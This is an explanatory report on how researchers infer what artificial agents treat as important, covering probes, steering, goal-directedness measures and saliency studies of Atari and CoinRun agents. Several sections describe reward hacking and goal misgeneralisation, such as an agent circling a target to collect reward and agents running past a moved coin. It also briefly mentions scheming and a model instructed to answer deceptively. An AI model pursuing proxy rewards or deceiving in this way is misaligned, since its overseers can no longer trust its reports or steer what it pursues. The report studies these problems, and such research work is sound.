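# How artificial agents represent what they treat as important

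## Internal states, goals and the tools for finding them

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that books travel for its user. The agents of most interest today are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training and is not written line by line. Developers specify "how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A trained agent responds to some things and ignores others, and it brings about some outcomes rather than others, but its code contains no list of priorities. If it has priorities, they are in the numbers that the network stores and computes. The field of interpretability studies those numbers, and its mechanistic branch also alters them to see what changes.

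### Networks and activations

A neural network processes its input through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. The input, such as the pixels of a game screen or text cut into short pieces (tokens), enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule such as turning negative results into zero, and passes on a new list. The list computed at one point for one input is an activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) compares the weights to what a person believes even while asleep, and the activations to what that person is judging right now.

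A single number in an activation usually does not stand for one thing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe single neurons that respond to several kinds of thing. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many numbers, and measure how far an activation points along each one. Barez and colleagues regard representing things as directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since networks store some things in curved or other non-linear forms.

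Language models are mostly transformers, a design in which every token has its own running vector (a list of numbers), the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so that it works as a communication channel between layers, in the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After n layers the stream holds

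hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ + mₙ),

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 add, and m₁ is what that layer's other component, a multilayer perceptron, adds. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's; the perceptron works on each token separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Once a layer has written information into the stream, it stays there until a later layer actively cancels it, a small fact that causes researchers a good deal of trouble.

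### What training rewards and what the agent pursues

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. The network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the trained policy runs just as well without it. But many such agents learn to estimate value, the reward expected from the present situation onward. That estimate is an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how good something is for the system rather than what that thing is like.

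Language models are trained differently. Developers first adjust a model's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on scored answers until it reliably plays a particular character, or persona, which by default is a helpful assistant. Neither step adds a goal as a separate component. The task of the moment usually arrives in the prompt. For example, Arghal and colleagues told a ready-made language model to walk to a square on a grid, and it did so with its weights unchanged.

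*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning researchers have long used "goal" to mean both maximising total reward and accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. In this report, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Researchers disagree about whether an internal state must represent that outcome. By this definition, what the designer wants, the reward and the agent's goal can all differ.

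A designer who wants an agent to reach a target may reward it for reaching intermediate points. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent learns to circle the target indefinitely, collecting reward without ever finishing. The reward encourages this behaviour even though the designer wanted the agent to reach the target.

An agent can learn a goal that differs from its reward even when the reward is right. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were consistent with everything that had happened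 in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for the reward functions that fit the trained agent's actions in every situation it visited during training.

Experience narrows the set of goals an agent might learn. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere. Both versions rewarded collecting the coin and differed only in the range of coin positions. So nobody can identify an agent's goal from its reward function alone, though the reward is still a clue. *Scheming AIs* (2023) says that a goal-directed model need not have reward as its goal, but that it is natural to expect its goals to be close to reward. The original CoinRun result fits both points, since the agent learned to go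 to the end of the level, where the coin was, rather than to the coin itself.

### Attending, valuing, pursuing

Calling something important to a system can mean that the system attends to it, values it or pursues it. A system attends to part of its input or knowledge when that part carries extra weight in what the system computes next. Salience is the measure of this weight. A system values something when an internal state ranks it as better or worse, and pursues something when its behaviour is organised to bring it about.

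Attending to something, valuing it and acting to bring it about usually occur together, but each can occur without the others. A flickering advertisement can catch the eye of a reader who has no opinion of the product and no plan to buy it. A woman may be glad whenever her home town's football team wins, although she never follows the matches and does nothing to help the team. A commuter on a day off, deep in thought about something else, may find that he has driven to the office. Every turn took him closer to a place he was not thinking about and did not want to go.

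The distinction matters for machines because evidence of one kind is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A game-playing agent has to register the enemies it avoids, so an observer cannot tell prizes from dangers by high salience alone. Utility can be misread in a similar way. It is a number assigned to each option so that the options an agent chooses get higher numbers, and an observer can compute these numbers from choices alone, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to them.

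### Five tools

A saliency map marks the parts of an input on which an output most depends. One common method computes, for each pixel, how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. The map can show where a decision is sensitive, but not how the network represents the highlighted region or what later layers do with it. Barez and colleagues add that different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same decision, and that some maps are insensitive to the network's own weights, which is a weakness in an explanation of the network.

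A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from another network's activations. The researcher records activations for many inputs, labels each input (enemy on screen, no enemy on screen), and fits the probe to predict the label. The simplest probe is linear, which means it uses a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can use. A more complex probe may compute the property itself from partial information, so a careful study also trains a probe on random labels and counts only the accuracy above that baseline.

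Steering adds a vector to an activation while the network runs: h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the vector and α the strength. The vector may be a probe's direction, or the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, such as requests a model refuses and requests it grants. If behaviour changes in the predicted way, the direction has some causal influence on it.

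An example with two-number activations shows how probes and steering are related. If the activation is (2, 1) and the probe direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the readout is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Steering by 1.5 units along the same direction adds (0.9, 1.2) to the activation, giving (2.9, 2.2), and the readout becomes 0.6 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 3.5. Arithmetic guarantees that the readout rises by exactly the 1.5 units added, whether or not the agent's behaviour changes.

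In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on a source input, then runs it on a target input while replacing part of one layer's activation with the same part from the source run. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied part carried something the output depends on. Patching can thus localise an influence to a layer, a token or a component. However, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the pair of inputs, the size of the patch and the measure of behaviour among the things that can alter the result.

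All these methods require a researcher to guess what to look for, or at least where, but a sparse autoencoder requires less guesswork. It is a second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and too much activity in the list. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction, and researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Chalmers discusses a well-known case from 2024, an autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The method can reveal concepts that nobody thought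 to probe for, but the labels remain guesses until an intervention confirms them.

### Decodable information and used information

If the next layer reads the activation (2, 1) from the earlier example only along the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the probe's, it receives 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. Steering changes the activation to (2.9, 2.2), but the layer still receives 0.8 × 2.9 − 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.0. Steering therefore raises the probe's readout from 2.0 to 3.5 without changing anything downstream, because the probe, though accurate, measures something the network does not use.

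In real networks, earlier computations leave information in the residual stream that later computations don't use, and a probe will detect it as readily as information they do use. Inputs also have correlated properties, so a probe may succeed by tracking a different property from the one its designer had in mind.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this worry by deleting the decodable information and checking whether the network got worse at its task. In the example, deletion subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation and leaves (0.8, −0.6), on which the probe reads zero. The paper found that high probing accuracy did not mean that the network used the information for its main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four requirements for a fair test: the information must be present; removing it must lower performance; the drop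 must be larger than the drop from removing as much random information; and putting the information back must restore performance. Even then, a null result is hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

The mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects a network's answer runs in both directions, so relying on probes alone can lead a researcher to the wrong layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count simple shapes, then compared probes with patching layer by layer. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contained shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes at the same positions did much worse, but patching did change the answer. Copying a shape's activation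 from a two-shape image onto the same shape in a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can detect in a language model and what affects the model's answers. They studied a probe for the truth of factual statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for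 alignment with the probe flipped 6% of answers, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The larger effect of the shared features is not very surprising, since the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative because it shows that the features that dominated the probe's readout mostly didn't change the answer, although they had more effect than chance. A similar pattern appears with concepts other than truth. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could decode the relation between an item and its parent category in all four models it tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the decoded directions often had only weak control over the model's output.

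Interventions also have weaknesses. A steering vector may disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the network never normally takes, so Barez and colleagues count successful steering as evidence of causal influence but do not call it an explanation. Goals are harder still to identify, because, as Chalmers observes, believing that a war has occurred is different from having that war as a goal, and the concept of war is active in both cases. Even if a probe detected the concept without error and steering confirmed that it affects what the system does next, a researcher would still not know whether the system was reporting the war, avoiding it or trying to start it.

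## What behaviour alone reveals about a goal

An observer who cannot look inside a system can still watch what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. If it gets the cheese every time, most people would say it was after the cheese. They would be less sure if it got the cheese four times in five, and if it got the cheese half the time, it might just be wandering.

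### The intentional stance as a formula

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals the "intentional stance". An observer who takes this stance predicts that a system will do what a rational system with certain beliefs and goals would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears will act as the climate changes, and using it doesn't require studying a bear's brain. For Dennett, an observer has good reason to attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether there is anything more to having a goal.

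MacDermott and colleagues turn the idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They begin with a utility function U, for instance +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. U alone predicts little, because a mouse that wants cheese may be bad at finding it. So they consider every average utility that some policy could achieve, and for each one they take the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Choosing the most random policy avoids any assumption about the mouse beyond how well it does. Together these policies form a set, Π_U, which covers every level of competence. The score of an observed policy π is

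MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ], with the maximum taken over all π′ in Π_U.

Here s is what the agent observes when it makes a decision, d is the option it takes, and n is the number of options it had. π′(d | s) is the probability that a candidate policy π′ gives to that option. The sum Σ runs over all the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the agent actually does. The first logarithm scores the candidate's prediction. It is zero if π′ gave the agent's choice a probability of 1, and more negative the less likely π′ made it. The second is the score for guessing at random among the n options. MEG is therefore how much the best-fitting candidate improves on guessing, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

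### A mouse with two choices

When there is only one decision, the candidates all have the form

π′(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from option d in situation s, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the choice is random, a large positive β almost always yields the best option, and a negative β favours the worst. For the mouse, the probability of moving toward the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

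If a mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting candidate has β = log 2, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average mark is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two options gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| Moves toward the cheese | Best-fitting β | Average log-probability | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
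| 80% | log 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −log 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

The last two rows show that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on U is accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. Giving a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random would distinguish the two.

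Doubling U or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. The highest possible score is the sum of log n over all decisions, so a long task can provide more evidence of a goal than a short one. An observer with no particular utility function in mind can search a whole class of them and keep the highest score. The researchers tested policies that sometimes acted at random in CliffWorld, a windy 4-by-10 grid where the agent must reach a corner without going over a cliff. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random actions to 0.04 with 60%.

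### Many rewards for one behaviour

MEG grades a goal that somebody proposes. Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for the goal itself: it starts from a policy and asks which reward function that policy maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of answers. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

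P_π V ≥ P_a V, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R.

R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy π and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V lists the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The condition means that, from every state, following the policy must be at least as good as taking a different action once and then following the policy.

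A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same reward. To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell proposed taking the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward function, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

Amin and Singh argue that some of the ambiguity is harmless. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves in every environment exactly like an agent with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because the two sets of rewards differ only in scale. They attribute the remaining ambiguity to a lack of experiments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which some of these paths cross, carries a smaller reward. An experimenter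 can find out by moving the walls. If the agent chooses y over x when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, then y is rewarding, and the distances show roughly how its reward compares with that of x. The CoinRun researchers ran a similar test when they moved the coin.

An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads could recover the whole reward function, up to the choice of units, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. The experimenter first identifies the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from worst to best. The experimenter can search for this indifference point in all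 states at once, halving the range of α each time, so d states and a permitted error of ε require only on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has such control over a real environment, so they also give a method for choosing the most informative experiments from a limited set.

### When the agent may be irrational

These results assume that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into the agent's policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward.

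So even a complete record of what the mouse would do in every situation it could meet fits several explanations. The mouse may love cheese and be good at getting it, or hate cheese and be very bad at avoiding it. It may also have no preferences and move this way regardless, or its only wish at each moment may be to make the move it makes.

Scientists usually settle such cases by preferring the simpler hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. Any planner and reward that fit the policy yield it by a trivial computation, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs need only a few lines of code beyond the policy, which puts them among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very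 little code, so the lover and the hater of cheese are about equally simple. A sensible account of a human being has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it more complex than the absurd accounts, and support this with evidence such as people's disagreements over what is rational. The proofs depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

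They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as rational or as a plausible goal, and that behaviour cannot supply them. People share many such assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what others want. MEG has one built in, because its candidates amount to a planner with a single adjustable number, β. Since β can be negative, the measure also leaves it unclear whether an agent is seeking cheese or trying and failing to avoid it.

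### Predicting a new situation

Someone deploying a system may care more about what it will do next than about its true goal. Bellot and colleagues ask how far an observer can predict this from the system's past behaviour. They make assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the system has a model of cause and effect and chooses the best action according to that model, that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

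In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In training, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has seen everything it did still cannot tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

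For two treatments, the smallest advantage that treatment d can have over treatment d* in the AI's estimation is

P_d(z, recovered) + P_d*(z, not recovered) − 1,

where z is the blood pressure in question and each P is a frequency in the training data under that treatment. If the result is positive, the observer can rule out d*. For treatment 1 over treatment 0 it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the other way round it is −0.8, so neither can be ruled out. Suppose instead that 90% of the training patients had had that blood pressure anyway, and that treatment 1 had cured all of them and treatment 0 none. The result would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Behaviour is a good guide to a new situation when something like it was already common in training.

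Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit the data but disagree about the best decision, so no other analysis of the same data can do better. Observations from several environments narrow the range. If the AI learns that something about a variable will change, but not what, past behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if the AI pursues a proxy for recovery and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. Someone who has only seen CoinRun agents play ordinary levels is in roughly this position. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour cannot show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

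### Unwilling or unable

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG gives both mice 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring first what a system can do. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_πc*] − E[R_π₀]),

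where E[R_π] is the agent's average performance on a task, E[R_π₀] is that of random actions, and E[R_πc*] is the best that an agent with the same capabilities could do. If random choices built towers 15 cm high on average, full use of the agent's abilities would give 18 cm, and the agent actually managed 17 cm, GD would be 2/3. A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1.

The researchers tested language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that had a typical error of 10% but could be repeated without limit. To find out how well the model could do, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of a single block, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. A second task was to divide blocks of known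 height into two towers as equal as possible, which tests how much effort a model puts into reasoning. In a third, the model also had to build those towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these demands and started with blocks of unknown height.

The eight models were three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. They were queried in March and April 2025 and have long since been superseded. Most did not fully use their abilities. All measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers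 almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model and not only the task. Conversation length did not explain the drop in measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it", though still far below what it was capable of, and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

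"Unwilling" may be too strong for these results. The method assumes that a model knows how to combine the steps, and that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. Everitt and colleagues checked the first assumption by reading the models' logs, and found that the models nearly always had the right plan. But they measured only directedness toward the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity effectively.

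### Is the goal in the agent or in the description?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They first remove the cheese from the grid. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering is optimal, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. However, MacDermott and colleagues had already proved the opposite for MEG. If nothing the agent does affects U, every policy achieves the same average utility, and the most random of these policies chooses every action with equal probability. Π_U then contains only that policy, so the score is log(1/n) − log(1/n) = 0 however the mouse behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.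 That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because a mouse's movements in an empty grid don't show whether it is pursuing cheese. Even a hungry mouse would score zero there, so a low score doesn't show that a goal is absent.

A stone that craves cheese also scores zero, because it has only one option and log 1 is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the proposition may cover this case, then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. If U depends only on ending up in the hole, all policies are equal and the score is still zero, but if U also depends on the route, the score can be positive. Their point is that the result depends on how the observer describes the outcome. They allow that measuring capability first, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with such cases. For the stone, though, that formula is undefined,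 because the stone's best performance equals its random performance and the denominator is therefore zero.

It is harder to tell how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or to keep it from other mice. In general, it is difficult to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with the same conditions plus another. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in CliffWorld from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When any utility function was allowed, the score stayed high, at about 35, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it was pursuing only those. Experiments like those of Amin and Singh can distinguish between particular candidate goals, for instance by replacing cheddar with mozzarella, but only once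 someone has thought of those candidates.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, and each observes the other's move while choosing its own. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the mathematics behind MEG does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could instead treat the second mouse as part of the environment, with fixed habits, and compute the first mouse's score as before. That score would hold only for a partner with those habits, and would not capture any bluffing between the two.

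Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead. They also reject attempts to detect goals in a network's activations, such as the classifier that Xu and Rivera (2024) trained in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They think the measures can still be useful, but that they depend on assumptions researchers should state. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. They point out that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal very little. Researchers who leave out the variable an agent cares about may also get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could show which variables matter to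 it, and they hope to compute MEG with utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input.

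## What Atari and CoinRun agents look at

A researcher can find out which parts of a scene matter to an agent by hiding them one at a time and checking whether the agent's decisions change. Video games suit this approach because nearly everything the agent observes is on the screen. The first studies, from 2017 to 2020, used small networks that each played a single game, usually one for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s.

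### Blurring the screen patch by patch

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained networks with two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. It scores every possible action, and a higher score makes an action more probable. The critic estimates value. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the agent selects its moves using only the actor's scores.

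To measure how much one patch of a frame I matters, they blurred it and ran the network again on the altered frame

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ multiplies two grids of numbers pixel by pixel. M is a mask whose values are highest at the centre of the patch and fall towards 0 away from it, so I′ is blurred inside the patch and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of the patch is

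S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u(I) is the list of the actor's scores for frame I. Suppose that blurring the ball changes the scores for up, down and stay from (2.0, 1.0, 0.0) to (1.0, 1.4, 0.2). The squared differences are 1.00, 0.16 and 0.04, and half their sum is 0.6. Repeating this for patches centred on every fifth pixel, and colouring the frame by the results, gives the map. A second map shows how far each blur moves the critic's value estimate. Squaring discards the direction of the change, so an object can light up equally whether the agent is chasing it or fleeing from it.

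The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from the maps that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and this particular opponent were predictable. As the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was salient, but the ball hardly was. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. In Space Invaders, one alien lit up in the actor's map before the agent shot at it, which they took as evidence of aiming. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, strong agents dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The critic's map lit up at the site of the tunnel within 20 frames and stayed lit for the next 70.

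*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* tested its saliency maps on agents for which the important pixels were known in advance. All the agents learned to copy an expert player. For one group, grey pixels at the top of each frame encoded the expert's most likely move, while a control group saw random pixels there. Both groups reached human-level scores and looked alike in play, but the maps highlighted those pixels only for the agents that could use them. Of 31 students who watched videos of one agent of each kind, 11 judged the control agent's strategy more robust, and 18 did after seeing the maps.

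### Changing the game to check the map

The hint pixels showed that a saliency map can pick out a cue that the experimenter already knows is important. Explaining an agent's strategy from a map is harder. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. All 46 equated bright regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. They also objected that blurring or masking pixels produces images that could never appear in the game, and that a network's response to such images may reveal little about how it plays.

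They instead altered the state of the game, such as the positions of objects or the score, and let the game draw the new screen. They watched an agent's saliency maps, wrote down three claims like those they had found in the literature, and tested each claim with three types of saliency map.

The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when all the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle sideways as well did not restore the original saliency pattern.

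The second concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent scored fewer points under each change, by different amounts, usually because it died early. The saliency of the displayed score followed almost the same course as in a normal game.

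The third claim was that enemies became salient as they came close, because the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relation to its saliency, and moving enemies closer or farther away hardly changed their saliency.

The tests supported none of the three claims. The tunnel and enemy tests compare maps with other maps, so they remove the support for those claims but don't show that the agent doesn't aim at tunnels or dodge nearby enemies. Showing that would require recording where it sends the ball or how it moves. The score test is more damaging to the maps because altering the score did change the agent's behaviour. The agent depended on the score in some way, yet the maps looked much the same whether an alteration ruined its play or barely affected it.

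Recent researchers have mostly followed the advice to alter the game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, released more than 200 variations of Atari games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory. Pong is again the clearest case. One common type of agent works out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which the game moves up and down with the ball. The agent plays worse if the opponent stands still while the ball is coming back, although this shouldn't affect a player who watches the ball. Maps for this agent highlight the ball and both paddles, the same things a sensible player would watch. They correctly show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not what the agent uses it for. Blüml and colleagues also had about 130 people play 15 games and then a variation of each, in most cases an easier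 one. People improved on 13 of the variations, while the most adaptable of the standard agents lost more than half its performance on 10.

Saliency maps are more useful when researchers combine them with tests of this kind. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency on each object and tracked the totals through training. In Breakout, agents trained with two of four algorithms ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, and agents trained with the other two with about 20%. Recolouring the bricks made the first group's scores collapse, but not the second group's. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which had little saliency, affected neither group. In a version of Pong with a second ball that never gained or lost the agent any points, some saliency stayed on that ball, and agents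 still went for it in some trials when they could reach only one of the two. The method counts saliency only on objects that the researchers have listed in advance.

Two papers from 2026 take the same approach further. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) requires an explanation to describe what the policy did when it was rerun from an edited state. Such an explanation is reliable but covers only that edit. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) altered irrelevant parts of the scene in front of robot controllers and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between the change in the robot's action and the change in its saliency map. The nearest equivalents in Amidar, which used reward instead of actions, were 0.04 to 0.27. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses saliency in training, masking the pixels that least affect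 an agent's value estimate so that the network learns from the rest.

### The coin, the wall and the way right

CoinRun agents ran past a moved coin to the end of the level, which is evidence that they were not seeking the coin. A year earlier, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had examined a network trained on the ordinary game in *Understanding RL Vision*. Since only the coin brings a reward, the network's value estimate amounts to its estimated probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay. They divided this estimate among the features in one hidden layer by raising the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and adding up each feature's contribution to the change in the estimate.

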